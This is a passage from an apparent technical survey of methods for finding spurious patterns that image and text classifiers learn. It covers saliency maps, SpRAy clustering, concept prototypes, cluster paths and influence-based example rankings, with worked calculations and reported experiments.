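Each εᵢ is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues recommend setting σ between 5% and 20% of the range of pixel values and using about 50 noisy copies; their own maps changed little with more.

There is no known correct map to compare these with, so Smilkov and colleagues judged theirs partly by whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. That standard is risky when the aim is to find unexpected patterns, because people who adjust the noise until the animal stands out could smooth away a faint highlight elsewhere.

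### A worked example with two features

To show that TFA can give the right answer, Bacha and George use ridge regression, a linear model that minimises squared error plus a penalty on large weights. The true rule is y = x₁ + x₂. All but one of the training points have the form (x₁, 0), so they contain no information about the second feature. The remaining point is (0, c), with label c.

The prediction for a test point x* is a sum over training points,

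f(x*) = Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢᵀA x*, where A = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹.

X holds the training inputs, one per row, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Take c = 2, λ = 1 and the test point (0, 1). Every training point lies on one of the axes, so A is diagonal, and its second entry is 1/(c² + λ) = 1/5. The informative point contributes

2 × (0 × 0 + 2 × 1/5) = 0.8.

The 2 at the front is the point's label, and the two terms in brackets belong to its two features. The other training points contribute nothing. The model therefore predicts 0.8, all of it from the second feature of one training point. (The true answer is 1, but the penalty shrinks the prediction.)

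In this example the test point contains the feature that matters, which makes it unlike the sheep. A small variation covers the missing square. Suppose the only training example is a sheep with label 1, whose features are a sheep's shape, with value 1, and a red square, with value 3. With λ = 1,

A = (1/11) × [10, −3; −3, 2].

The test sheep has the shape but no square, so x* = (1, 0). The training sheep's shape contributes 10/11, or about 0.91, and its square contributes 3 × (−3/11), or about −0.82. The prediction is their sum, about 0.09, compared with 0.5 if the training sheep had no square. The training sheep's square lowers the test sheep's score because the model relies mostly on the square to fit the label, and the test sheep doesn't have one.

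Gradient cosine leaves out A, but dividing by the length of g has a similar effect. In this model each gradient points along its input, so the cosine between the gradients for the two sheep images is 1/√10, or about 0.32. It would be 1 without the red square. A feature can therefore change the score even when the test input lacks it.

The ridge calculation also differs from the pixel formula because it multiplies each feature's value by the prediction's sensitivity to that feature, which gives the feature's contribution. The pixel formula gives only a sensitivity. In Bacha and George's example, a sensitivity map would mark the second feature of nearly every training point, even though that feature is zero in all but one of them. So a bright area on a pixel map shows where a change would matter, which is not always where the influence came from.

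### Testing the highlighted pixels

Bacha and George checked their maps on CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained a small network on 90% of the training images and set the rest aside. For each of 50 test images, they used gradient cosine to pick the 20 most helpful set-aside images, which made 1,000 pairs.

They then kept only the highest-scoring pixels of each chosen image, replaced the others with the dataset's average value, and trained the network on the result for one step. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen pixels. A negative number means the step reduced the loss on the test image.

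| Pixels kept | Change in test loss, random pixels | Change in test loss, highest-scoring pixels | Advantage of highest-scoring pixels (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.083 | −0.156 | 0.073 (0.030 to 0.116) |
| 20% | +0.083 | −0.078 | 0.161 (0.108 to 0.215) |
| 30% | +0.074 | −0.042 | 0.116 (0.068 to 0.164) |
| 50% | −0.009 | −0.066 | 0.058 (0.015 to 0.100) |
| 70% | −0.079 | −0.100 | 0.021 (−0.016 to 0.057) |
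| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 | 0 |

Keeping the top 20% of pixels changed the test loss by 0.161 more in the helpful direction than keeping random pixels did. At 70% there was no clear gap, as expected, since the two versions then share most of their pixels.

About half of the advantage at 20% comes from the harm done by the random pixels. Scattered pixels on a plain background hardly look like a photograph, while the highest-scoring pixels of a smoothed map probably form clumps that preserve some shapes. A random patch of the same size would have been a stricter comparison. The intervals may also be too narrow, because they treat the 1,000 pairs as independent even though each test image appears in 20 of them.

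Bacha and George describe this check as masking and retraining, but it used one extra training step on a finished model. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that retraining without an example measures what it contributed to the model, while further training measures how sensitive the finished model is to it. Bacha and George's check is even further from measuring contribution, because the model had never trained on the set-aside images.

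A single training step is also the easiest test for a gradient-based score, because the product g′ · g estimates the effect of one small step. When Wei and colleagues trained models further with and without particular examples, the scores from gradient products and cosines matched the real effects best at first and progressively less as training continued. The match was much poorer on CIFAR-10 than on tables of numbers. The one-step check therefore supports the claim that the maps find pixels the model would learn from next, but nobody has shown in this way that they find the pixels it learned from before.

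### From a planted square to natural patterns

A red square in a fixed corner is a very easy pattern to recognise. Bacha and George also used TFA on a mistake they hadn't planted, in which a network trained on 20 kinds of object classified a sheep as a dog. They looked for the training images that most opposed the correct label. One showed a dalmatian that looked rather like the sheep. Another contained both a dog and a sheep, and its map highlighted the dog.

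This explanation of the mistake is plausible, but it doesn't identify a pattern as clearly as the square did. The model might have responded to the dalmatian's colouring, its pose or something else the two animals share. One would also expect images labelled "dog" to oppose "sheep", and the dog in them to matter. Bacha and George didn't remove the two images and retrain the model to see whether the mistake went away.

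A pattern's effect also depends on how common it is. In another experiment, Bacha and George trained networks to recognise dogs, ships and cars, and varied the share of training dogs with a coloured patch from none to all. As the share rose, the networks soon began to mistake ships with patches for dogs, but they still recognised dogs without patches until almost all the training dogs had one. Mistakes caused by a missing pattern may therefore be rare in natural data, where few patterns appear with nearly every member of a class.

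The pixel maps in this experiment put more of their highlights inside the patch as it became more common. But Bacha and George measured this only for test ships that carried the patch, where an ordinary saliency map might also have revealed it. Their evidence for detecting patterns missing from the test image is still the sheep pictures.

Some patterns, such as a tint over the whole image, have no specific location to highlight. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons? Evaluating Plausibility and Behavioral Change in Explanation-Guided Learning*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added either a coloured square, a type of background or a tint. Training the model on the clothing alone worked best against squares and strongly predictive backgrounds. It helped less with the tint, which also covers the clothing. A TFA map would have the same problem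 with tinted sheep, because a highlight on the animal could mean that the model had used either its shape or its colour.

Dembinsky and colleagues also trained models to make their saliency maps highlight the clothing. This raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but it raised accuracy without the planted pattern by at most 1.6 points. A map that highlights the right object is therefore poor evidence that the model has stopped relying on something else.

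Some patterns are invisible even to someone looking straight at the image. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) stud­ies the traces that cameras and JPEG compression leave in pixels. In ordinary training collections, these traces are weakly related to the subject of the picture. For instance, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. The researchers gave each class in a large photo collection its own JPEG setting and varied how many of its images they compressed that way. Models trained on data with a strong link between class and JPEG setting did worse on the original test images, but better on test images compressed by the same rule.

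Gradient cosine might retrieve training images with the relevant compression, and a pixel map might be accurate, but a person would see only ordinary photographs with scattered highlights. Comparing the files' compression settings and camera data would be more likely to reveal the pattern than looking at the pictures.

Medical images pose a similar problem. Neural networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, which clinicians generally can't do reliably. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces visual inspection with a comparison of three models: the model under test, one trained on the same task with balanced data, and one trained to predict sex. For each model, image regions are ranked by their typical importance. If the tested model's ranking resembles the sex-prediction model's, the tested model may be using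 sex as a shortcut. This method can detect patterns nobody can see and distinguish local ones from diffuse ones, but someone must first suspect that sex is the shortcut and have each patient's sex on record.

Bacha and George hope to replace pixels with concepts that people can name. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, do something similar for models that handle both pictures and text. They break the model's internal representation into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at any point, and divide a training example's influence among them. They can then trace each feature's share to phrases and image regions in the example. On a set of questions about pictures, switching off the 256 most influential features changed 38.3% of one model's answers, while switching off the 256 most active features changed 8.3%.

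A feature called "red square" would be easier to interpret than a bright corner. However, Yao and colleagues train their features to occupy a few compact regions of an image. This suits squares and animals but may make a tint or a compression trace harder to find.

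## Watermarked cartons and other image groups: finding patterns shared by many examples

Bacha and George could trace the red square because they had a misclassified sheep to start from. There is no such starting point when a pattern causes no mistakes on the held-out images. An alternative is to run the classifier on a whole collection, group the images by how the model processes them, and look at each group. Ebert and colleagues did this with texts, grouping those with similar important words. For images, researchers have compared saliency maps, internal features and the effects of blurring.

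### Grouping saliency maps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, introduced spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching his trainer's reactions.) The method has four steps:

1. Compute a saliency map for every image with a given label. Lapuschkin and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the model's score for the label and passes it backwards through the network. Each neuron divides its share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so the pixel scores add up to the original score.
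2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size, such as 20 × 20 cells.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, and look for groups with many links inside them and few links to other groups.
4. Decide how many groups there are, then look at images and maps from each.

Steps 3 and 4 use a technique called spectral clustering. Let W be a matrix whose entry for maps i and j is 1 if either is among the other's nearest neighbours, and 0 otherwise. Let D be a diagonal matrix with each map's number of links. The eigenvalues of

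L = D − W

show how the maps divide, because the number of zeros among them equals the number of completely separate groups. Suppose there are five maps, with three linked to one another and the other two linked to each other. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, so there are two groups. A weak link of weight 0.1 between the groups would raise the second zero to about 0.08, still far below the next eigenvalue. With real images, people therefore look for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump, called an eigengap. Lapuschkin and colleagues use a normalised version of L so that they can compare labels with different numbers of images.

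### The horses with a copyright tag

The best-known case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used as a benchmark for years. An older type of classifier, which summarises small local features of an image as "Fisher vectors", recognised horses about as well as a neural network did. Its average precision was 80.5%, compared with 81.6% for the network.

SpRAy divided the older model's saliency maps for horse images into four groups. The maps in one group highlighted a horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The maps in the remaining two groups highlighted a copyright tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag, which came from a website of horse pictures.

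The tag probably formed two groups because shrinking tall and wide photographs to the same grid puts the tag in different cells. A pattern that appeared in a different place in every image might not form a group.

Lapuschkin and colleagues edited images to confirm that the model relied on the tag. When they removed it from a horse photograph, the model no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the model labelled the car a horse. Removing the tag hardly changed the neural network's prediction.

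The horse case shows that SpRAy can recover a known pattern, since researchers had already found the tag by looking at individual maps. Someone unaware of the tag could still have used the eigenvalues to decide which classes to inspect. An appendix to *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* ranks the 20 classes by how clearly their maps split into groups. For the older model, "horse" came first and "boat" second, with a noticeable gap before the third. The boat maps showed that the model relied on water and often counted the boats themselves as evidence against "boat".

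SpRAy also found a pattern that the researchers had missed when they inspected the neural network's maps for all 20 classes. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had filled the empty margins by repeating the pixels at the border. In aeroplane photographs this usually produced a plain blue strip, which the network had learned to use as evidence for "aeroplane". Changing how the margins were filled strongly affected the network's output.

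Grouping the photographs themselves worked less well. When the researchers tried this with the horse images, the results reflected the scene and its colours, and no group of tagged images stood out. The tag covers few pixels, so it has little effect on how similar two photographs are, but it can dominate a saliency map.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended SpRAy by using the eigenvectors from the clustering step to plot each map as a point on a plane. People can then look for groups by eye, which mattered in later tests.

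### The carton class: a typical watermark and untypical cats

A saliency map shows where the important pixels are but not what the model detected there. Two maps with a bright centre look alike even if the model used an animal's fur in one image and a logo printed over the fur in the other. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) present prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), a method that compares images by concepts instead. Here, a concept is whatever one of the network's internal features responds to, such as feathers or the colour red.

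For each training image, PCX calculates how much every internal feature contributed to the score for the image's class. A simple way to do this is to multiply the feature's activation A at each position in the image by the gradient of the class score f, and add up the results:

νᵢ = Σ Aᵢ · ∂f/∂Aᵢ.

Dreyer and colleagues mainly use LRP, which serves the same purpose. Either way, a feature that is active but doesn't affect the score gets a contribution near zero. Each image is now a list of contributions, ν, and PCX describes the lists for one class as a mixture of bell-shaped clouds:

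p(ν) = Σᵢ λᵢ N(ν; μᵢ, Cᵢ).

Here λᵢ is the share of images in cloud i, μᵢ is its centre and Cᵢ describes its shape. Each centre is a prototype, which people can inspect by looking at the nearest training image and at pictures that illustrate its most important features. If p(ν) is low, the model processed the image unusually for its class. The difference ν − μᵢ shows which features contributed more or less than usual. For one flamingo photograph, water contributed more than in the prototype and red contributed less.

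The "carton" class of ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, shows why it helps to inspect both typical and unusual images. The most characteristic feature of the carton prototype responded to a grey Chinese watermark across the whole picture. Someone who looked only at outliers would have missed it, because the watermark was part of how the model normally recognised cartons.

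Dreyer and colleagues found a cluster of training images, far from the prototype, that showed cats sitting in cartons. In these images, features that respond to cats raised the score for "carton". When the researchers allowed more prototypes per class, the cat images got their own prototype, so whether they count as typical or unusual depends partly on the number of prototypes.

The watermark is clearly spurious, since it is unrelated to what the picture shows. It is harder to say whether the cats are spurious, because people like to photograph cats in boxes, and the link between the two may well hold in new photographs too. As with the water behind waterbirds, the answer depends on the task.

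Prototypes for other classes revealed similar patterns, such as dogs with tennis balls and white wolves behind fences. Others revealed mislabelled images, such as tigers in the "tiger cat" class and buses in the "passenger car" class, which is meant for railway carriages. In the "Windsor tie" class, many training images had low resolution, and the network had learned to treat blur as evidence for a tie. It labelled a blurry picture from an unrelated collection as a Windsor tie. Blur, like a tint, would be hard to spot on a pixel map, but PCX showed that it was the main feature the picture shared with the prototype.

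Dreyer and colleagues also tested whether contributions are better than plain activations for sorting images. They mixed images from eight related animal classes, fitted eight prototypes and counted how often new images went to the right one. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Contributions calculated with LRP were right 56% to 71% of the time, depending on the network, and activations 25% to 42%. Contributions may do better partly because they depend on the class whose score they explain. They could therefore separate images of different species more easily than subgroups within a single class, where a spurious pattern would usually be.

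PCX's estimates of the shape of each cloud also become unstable when there are few images. The user still largely decides how many prototypes to fit. More prototypes describe the data in finer detail, but they change more when the researchers leave out part of the data.

### Following groups through the network

PCX examines one layer of a network at a time. *Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) records which group an image belongs to at several layers. The method runs the training images through the model, then uses the k-means algorithm to sort the activations at each selected layer into a chosen number of groups, each with a central point. A new image joins the group with the nearest centre at each layer. An image that falls into group 2, then group 5, then group 1 has the cluster path 2→5→1. People can then look at the images that share a path.

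To test the method, Kroeger and Bindschaedler planted a pattern in CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs. They put a red patch on cats and a blue patch on dogs with 90% probability. A small network trained on these images was 96.5% accurate on test images patched the same way. When they randomised the patch colours, accuracy fell to 54%, so the network depended heavily on the patches.

They then divided the activations at four layers into two, two, two and three groups. This allows 24 paths, but three paths covered almost all of the 10,000 images:

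| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patch colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 blue |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | 4,567 red |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | A mixture |

The large numbers aren't very informative, because almost all the images with blue patches are dogs, so a network that recognised dogs perfectly would produce a similar first row. The exceptions are more informative. Of the 52 cats on the "dog" path, at least 50 had a blue patch, and of the 41 dogs on the "cat" path, at least 36 had a red one. These images followed the path for their patch colour, as expected if colour determined the path.

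This test was easy because ordinary saliency maps also highlighted the red and blue patches. The researchers also chose three groups for the last layer after noticing that one region didn't fit the link between colour and animal. Someone unaware of the link would have had less reason to choose three.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler also looked for patterns they hadn't planted in a network that classifies celebrities' hair as black, brown, blond, grey or bald. One path for grey hair contained men in formal suits. One path for blond hair contained mostly women against warm, earth-coloured backgrounds, and it included several people with brown hair whom the model had classified as blond. The researchers suspect that background colour and gender outweighed hair colour. That's plausible, but warm light could also make brown hair look lighter.

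The number of paths grows quickly in larger models. A vision transformer trained on about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs produced 28,712 different paths, even though the researchers used only four of its layers. The 1,000 most common paths covered 47% of the images, so someone who looked at pictures from all 1,000 would still miss the paths that more than half of the images followed.

### Looking for exceptions to a shared rule

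Another approach is to look for images that a model's usual rule doesn't fit, rather than group images that the model handles alike. Kumar (2026) proposes a simple way to do this in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*. Kumar reasons that a network learns one shared rule for most images, such as "water in the background means waterbird", and memorises the training images that break the rule. Memorised answers should be more fragile, so the method blurs every training image and flags those whose predicted label changes.

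Kumar's method uses the finished model and needs no information about the misleading pattern. Some earlier methods look for exceptions early in training, before the network has learned to fit them, so someone has to decide when to look. People often make that decision using images whose backgrounds they have already labelled.

Kumar tested it on Waterbirds, a collection in which most birds appear against the background that matches their type:

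| Training images | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

Only 169 of the 462 flagged images (36.6%) were true exceptions. But for someone looking for a pattern, the difference between the flagged images and the rest matters more. Birds on land make up 5% of all waterbirds but about half of the flagged waterbirds, and birds on water make up 5% of all landbirds but about a third of the flagged landbirds. People might well notice differences this large if they saw the flagged images next to the rest.

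Kumar used the flags to retrain the model rather than showing the images to people. Retraining sampled equally from four groups: flagged and unflagged landbirds, and flagged and unflagged waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the model does worst, rose from 57.3% to 80.8%. It reached 85.8% with the true group labels, so the flags provided about four-fifths of the gain from true labels. They helped much less with landbirds on water, where accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, compared with 89.7% using true labels.

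Memorisation may not explain these results. Before retraining, the model already classified most new birds on the wrong background correctly, so it must have learned something about the birds themselves. Blurring removes the fine detail of a bird but leaves the broad colours of the background. If the model uses both, blurring would change its prediction mainly when they indicate different classes, even if it had memorised nothing.

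A blur strong enough to hide a bird's features would also hide a small copyright tag. In the horse photographs, the method might therefore flag the tagged images, which follow the shared rule, instead of the exceptions. Kumar reports results for only one dataset, training run and blur setting, so it's unclear how well the method works elsewhere.

### SpRAy with rare exceptions and complex patterns

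The horse tag was a distinct mark in about a fifth of the horse images. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under harder conditions in their 2026 study of methods for repairing biased models. Many of those methods require labels showing which training images contain the misleading pattern, and SpRAy was the only broadly suitable tool the researchers knew of for producing them without labelling every image by hand.

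The researchers used five sets of images. For four of them, they made collections of 1,000 images, 800 for training and 200 for validation, and linked the pattern to the correct label in two ways. In the symmetric version, 98% of the images in each class had the value of the pattern that matched the class. In the asymmetric version, only one class had this 98% match, and the other was split evenly. Each group of exceptions therefore contained ten images, eight of them for training. The fifth set, 1,507 microscope pictures of ovarian follicles, already had a natural link between follicle size and stage of growth, which the researchers left unchanged.

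For each set, they trained a network, ran SpRAy on it and compared the resulting groups with the true ones. The last column below gives the share of images in each SpRAy group that really belonged there, from the worst group to the best:

| Task | Misleading pattern | Correct images in SpRAy's groups |
|---|---|---|
| Is a small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background | 81.8% to 100% |
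| Is the person smiling? | Opacity of a watermark | Symmetric: 20.0% to 99.4%; asymmetric: no usable groups |
| Is the person blond? | Gender | No usable groups in either version |
| Does the tissue contain cancer? | Colour cast from the hospital | Asymmetric: 64.5% to 99.8%; symmetric: usable for one class only |
| Is the follicle growing? | Size of the follicle | 63.4% to 96.5% |

SpRAy worked reliably only for the squares, where the pattern was simple and easy to see. It did badly on the watermark, even though a similar mark had been the main example used to demonstrate the method. Here every face had a watermark and only its opacity varied, so the saliency maps showed no clear division between images with and without the pattern.

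The 20% figure is less discouraging if the goal is only to find a pattern. SpRAy put 30 images in that group, including six of the class's ten true exceptions, so exceptions were ten times as common in the group as in the class as a whole. A careful viewer might notice that, but the group is a poor basis for repairing the model. One repair method raised the average accuracy across the groups from 51.3% to 68.7% with true labels, but only to 57.0% with SpRAy's labels.

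Even these results took a lot of work by people who knew what they were looking for. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, possibly because the groups differed so much in size, so the researchers plotted the saliency data in several ways and drew boundaries around the clusters by hand. They also had to choose which layer of the network to analyse. An intermediate layer gave the clearest groups for the squares, while layers near the end usually worked better for the other sets. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know about the pattern could get the same results.

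Clear saliency maps weren't a reliable sign of success either. Some maps of faces were easy to read but produced poor groups, while less readable maps of the squares produced good ones. Success seemed to depend on whether the maps were consistent within a group and different between groups. With only ten exceptions in a group, there may have been too little repetition for these similarities and differences to show.

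SpRAy sometimes found a different pattern from the one the researchers wanted. In the tissue images, it grouped pictures partly covered by a black bar. All of these happened to be in the healthy class, so the bar perfectly predicted the class of the images that had it. In the blond-hair set, SpRAy often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender count these as failures because they aimed to recover the intended groups. For someone looking for unexpected patterns, the black bar might have been a useful discovery. Delzer and Bender had no labels for evaluating the new patterns, so it's unclear how much the models relied on them.

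### Why a cluster is only a candidate

A clustering algorithm can produce groups even when there is nothing important to find. For example, k-means divides any set of images into as many groups as the user requests. Groups based on activations can also reflect features that the final decision ignores, and Kroeger and Bindschaedler describe their paths as evidence of correlation, not causation. Saliency maps and PCX are more directly related to the decision because they measure contributions to the model's score, but their results still depend on how they calculate those contributions.

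The tagged horse photographs came from the same website, so, like the patched skin lesions, they may share other features, such as a style or a typical pose. The edited horse and car pictures are better evidence that the tag was responsible, because only the tag changed.

Someone could easily mistake the hurdles in the horse photographs for the feature the neural network relied on, because it recognised horses more often in pictures with hurdles. According to *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, its saliency maps instead highlighted the horse, photographed from the front in mid-jump, and the rider's knees. The older model's maps did highlight the hurdles. Removing the hurdles from the pictures would be a stronger test of whether each model relied on them.

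Tests on a network's internal features leave a similar gap. Dreyer and colleagues switched off the features that mattered most to a prototype and measured how far the class score fell. A drop can show that the network uses a feature, but "Chinese watermark" is a person's description of the pictures that activate it, and the feature might respond to any pale writing. Adding the watermark to pictures without one, and other kinds of writing to similar pictures, would help distinguish these possibilities.

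The lack of a cluster doesn't show that a model is free of spurious patterns either. In the asymmetric version of the smiling task, Delzer and Bender couldn't get usable groups from SpRAy, but the network was only 1.0% accurate on the worst combination of expression and watermark, where guessing would give 50%.

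## Spam and image classifiers: unusual training examples that crowd out informative ones

Clustering is used to find patterns that many images share. A ranked list of training examples for a single prediction is much quicker to read, but a few unusual examples can fill most of it. A mislabelled photograph may rank near the top for hundreds of unrelated test images, ahead of the photographs that share a pattern with those images.

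### Why the same examples keep appearing

Badly fitted training examples tend to get high influence scores because their gradients are large. Suppose a two-class model is 99% sure that a spam message in the training set is spam, and that someone mislabelled a nearly identical message as legitimate. In the last layer, a message's gradient is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the opposite of its training label. That probability is 1% for the first message and about 99% for the second, so the second gradient is about 99 times as long.

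Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* when a training example with a large gradient outranks a more relevant one. After the Hessian rescales the gradients of the training example and the test input, the influence score is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose a training example that closely matches the test input has a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.9. An outlier with a gradient of length 50 needs a cosine of only 0.02 to outrank it. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiment, few images had very large gradients, but influence functions selected only those images.

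*RelatIF* identified the most influential training image for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs and found only 2,279 different images. The model gave these images' labels an average probability of 43%, so it had fitted many of them badly.

The same paper has an example of how such a list could mislead. A network that predicts the language of a surname correctly labelled "Vasyukov" as Russian. The six most influential training names included "Tokovoi", "Bakai", "Jugai" and "Mihailutsa", all Russian names that the model misclassified as Japanese. The names were on the list because the model got them wrong. But five of the six end in a vowel, so a reader might conclude that the model associates final vowels with Russian, even though "Vasyukov" ends in a consonant.

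Outliers can also push out the examples that do contain the pattern. Tailor and colleagues planted small black-and-white grids in CIFAR-10 photographs, using a different grid for each of the ten classes. They put each grid on 50 training photographs of its class and gave those photographs the label of the next class. The model learned to make the same mistake on nearly every test photograph with a grid. For each of 100 such test photographs, the researchers checked how many of the 50 relevant training photographs appeared in a method's top 50:

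| Method | Relevant photographs found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.1% |
| Gradient product | 1.0% |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | 5.8% |
| Similarity of representations | 98.5% |
| Tailor and colleagues' information score | 100% |

The model had learned the grids well, so these photographs probably had small gradients. The influence function did better at the top of its list, where it typically ranked a relevant photograph first or second. But someone looking at the list who saw one photograph with a grid among many without one would have little reason to think the grid mattered.

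### Relative influence, and when an outlier is the reason

The remedy in *RelatIF* is relative influence, the score used earlier on film reviews. One version divides each influence score by the square root of the training example's influence on itself:

I(z, z′) / √I(z, z).

If z's gradient becomes ten times longer, the top and bottom of this fraction both grow tenfold, so the score stays the same. Tailor and colleagues show that for a model with a single output, the size of the score doesn't depend on z's label, which would explain why mislabelled examples no longer stand out.

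With relative influence, more than 8,000 different training images appeared as the top example for at least one of the 10,000 test photographs, and the model gave the labels of these training images an average probability of over 90%. For the name "Vasyukov", the list changed to "Gasyukov", "Tsayukov" and other names ending in "kov", a much more believable pattern.

In a retraining test on handwritten digits, the top examples by relative influence appeared to matter nearly as much to the prediction being explained as those by plain influence, and much less to other predictions. Removing the top example by plain influence raised the test loss by 0.0106 on average, compared with about 0.0085 for relative influence, and the margins of error overlapped. Removing the top example by relative influence had about a tenth as much effect on the rest of the training set.

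However, a training example that breaks a pattern also has a high loss, and it may be the one the reader needs to see. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) defines a class outlier as a training example with high loss, typically one that looks partly like another class. The paper tests whether explanations still reveal a pattern when a method suppresses such examples.

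Researchers planted three rules, each with some exceptions, in a collection of text messages labelled "spam" or "ham" (legitimate). For instance, they added 110 messages in French and labelled 88 as spam and 22 as ham. They then explained predictions for messages that met a rule's condition, and measured what share of the retrieved training messages also met it. The share was 76% to 82% with plain influence, depending on how many messages were retrieved, but only 20% to 30% with relative influence. On a separate set of dog and fish photographs, relative influence had retrieved images that were more similar to the test image, with less repetition. A method can therefore seem better on relevance and variety but make the rule a model learned harder to detect.

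The same group's paper on its own method gives the results for each rule. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *AIDE*, looked for messages that followed the rule among the supporting examples and messages that broke it among the opposing ones:

| Method | French means spam: followed / broke | Short with a question mark means spam: followed / broke | Four digits in a row means ham: followed / broke |
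|---|---|---|---|
| Plain influence | 93% / 91% | 52% / 74% | 85% / 86% |
| Relative influence | 59% / 25% | 22% / 10% | 31% / 15% |
| TracIn | 22% / 30% | 29% / 38% | 37% / 31% |
| AIDE | 99% / 90% | 88% / 80% | 90% / 87% |

Relative influence did worst on the messages that broke a rule. The researchers say that the conflicting labels caused high losses for both kinds of message, especially the minority that broke the rule. Relative influence may have worked so well on the film ratings described earlier because a rating in a review seldom contradicts the label.

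Relative influence removes the advantage that high-loss examples get from their large gradients, but it doesn't penalise them. It ranks examples by gradient direction alone. The rule-breaking messages evidently didn't rank highly on direction, which suggests that plain influence found them largely because the model fitted them badly. This makes plain influence a fragile way to find a pattern, because in a dataset with many labelling mistakes, the mistakes would have the same advantage.

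*RelatIF* suggests that someone whose data contain spurious examples may want to look at both rankings, which seems sensible for detecting patterns. An example that ranks high in both is relevant to this prediction. If an example tops only the plain ranking, and does so for many inputs, it is worth checking for a wrong label.

### Supporting, opposing and contrasting examples

AIDE keeps outliers if they resemble the test input, and sorts the influential examples into four lists. It uses two facts about each training example: whether its influence score supports or opposes the prediction, and whether its label matches the prediction. Take the malignant lesion that the biased model calls benign because of a coloured patch, and suppose that the training data include some exceptions to the link between patches and benign lesions. The four lists should then look like this:

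| List | Influence | Training label | Likely contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Positive | Benign | Benign lesions with patches |
| Support by contrast | Positive | Malignant | Malignant lesions without patches |
| Oppose | Negative | Malignant | Malignant lesions with patches |
| Oppose by contrast | Negative | Benign | Benign lesions without patches |

The images in the first list all have both a patch and a benign lesion, so that list alone can't show whether influence follows the patch or the diagnosis. The other lists show that it follows the patch. The last two lists consist entirely of exceptions, which are the high-loss examples that relative influence tends to leave out.

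To fill each list, AIDE first discards all but the extreme influence scores. From the rest it picks a small set E that scores well on

Σ (α × influence + β × similarity to the test input) + γ × diversity,

where the sum runs over the examples in E, influence means the size of the score, and diversity is one minus the average similarity between pairs in E. Nematov and colleagues used α = 0.2, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.5. Nobody compared AIDE with plain nearest neighbours on the planted rules, so its good results there may owe more to similarity than to influence. French messages, for example, probably resemble other French messages in most language models.

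The paper's main illustration is a message that the classifier correctly labelled as spam. The four training messages at the top of the plain influence ranking were near-copies of one another, all labelled spam, so a reader would learn only that similar texts had been spam. AIDE showed more varied spam messages, along with legitimate messages that supported the prediction by contrast. The researchers note that outliers weren't a problem here because the message was so clearly spam.

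A second message, a joke about a future full of old ladies with tattoos, was harder to classify. Its label was "spam". The supporting examples included two similar observations about life, one on drivers and one on teenagers, both also labelled spam. The opposing examples were legitimate personal messages, such as friends working out how much to spend on alcohol. Nematov and colleagues infer that whoever labelled the data treated aphorisms as spam. This is a good candidate for an unexpected pattern, but the third supporting example was an affectionate note. All three read like texts that people forward to each other, so that could be the pattern instead. Counting the labels of all the aphorisms and affectionate notes in the training set would help to decide between these explanations.

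AIDE also suggested that a model that sorts photographs of dogs and fish may rely on the presence of people. The model had labelled a fish as a dog. Both the supporting and the opposing examples contained people, while the fish photographs that supported the prediction by contrast did not. This matches the arrangement in the table, with people in place of patches. The researchers then found other misclassified fish photographs with people in them. They didn't report how many fish photographs with people the model got right, or edit the people out, so the evidence that the model relies on them is incomplete.

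AIDE shows only the two supporting lists when the user believes a prediction is correct, the "support" and "oppose" lists when it is ambiguous, and all four when it is wrong. Showing fewer lists saves reading, but a spurious pattern often produces correct predictions, and in those cases the user would never see the exceptions. Someone looking for patterns should probably ask for all four lists every time.

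### Diversity and joint coverage

Choosing diverse examples avoids near-copies, but it can reintroduce outliers. Suppose a method has six candidate examples: a group of three, a group of two, and one outlier. Similarity is 0.9 within each group, 0.2 between the groups, and 0 between the outlier and everything else. If the method can show only two examples, the most diverse pair is the outlier and any other example, because their similarity is 0.

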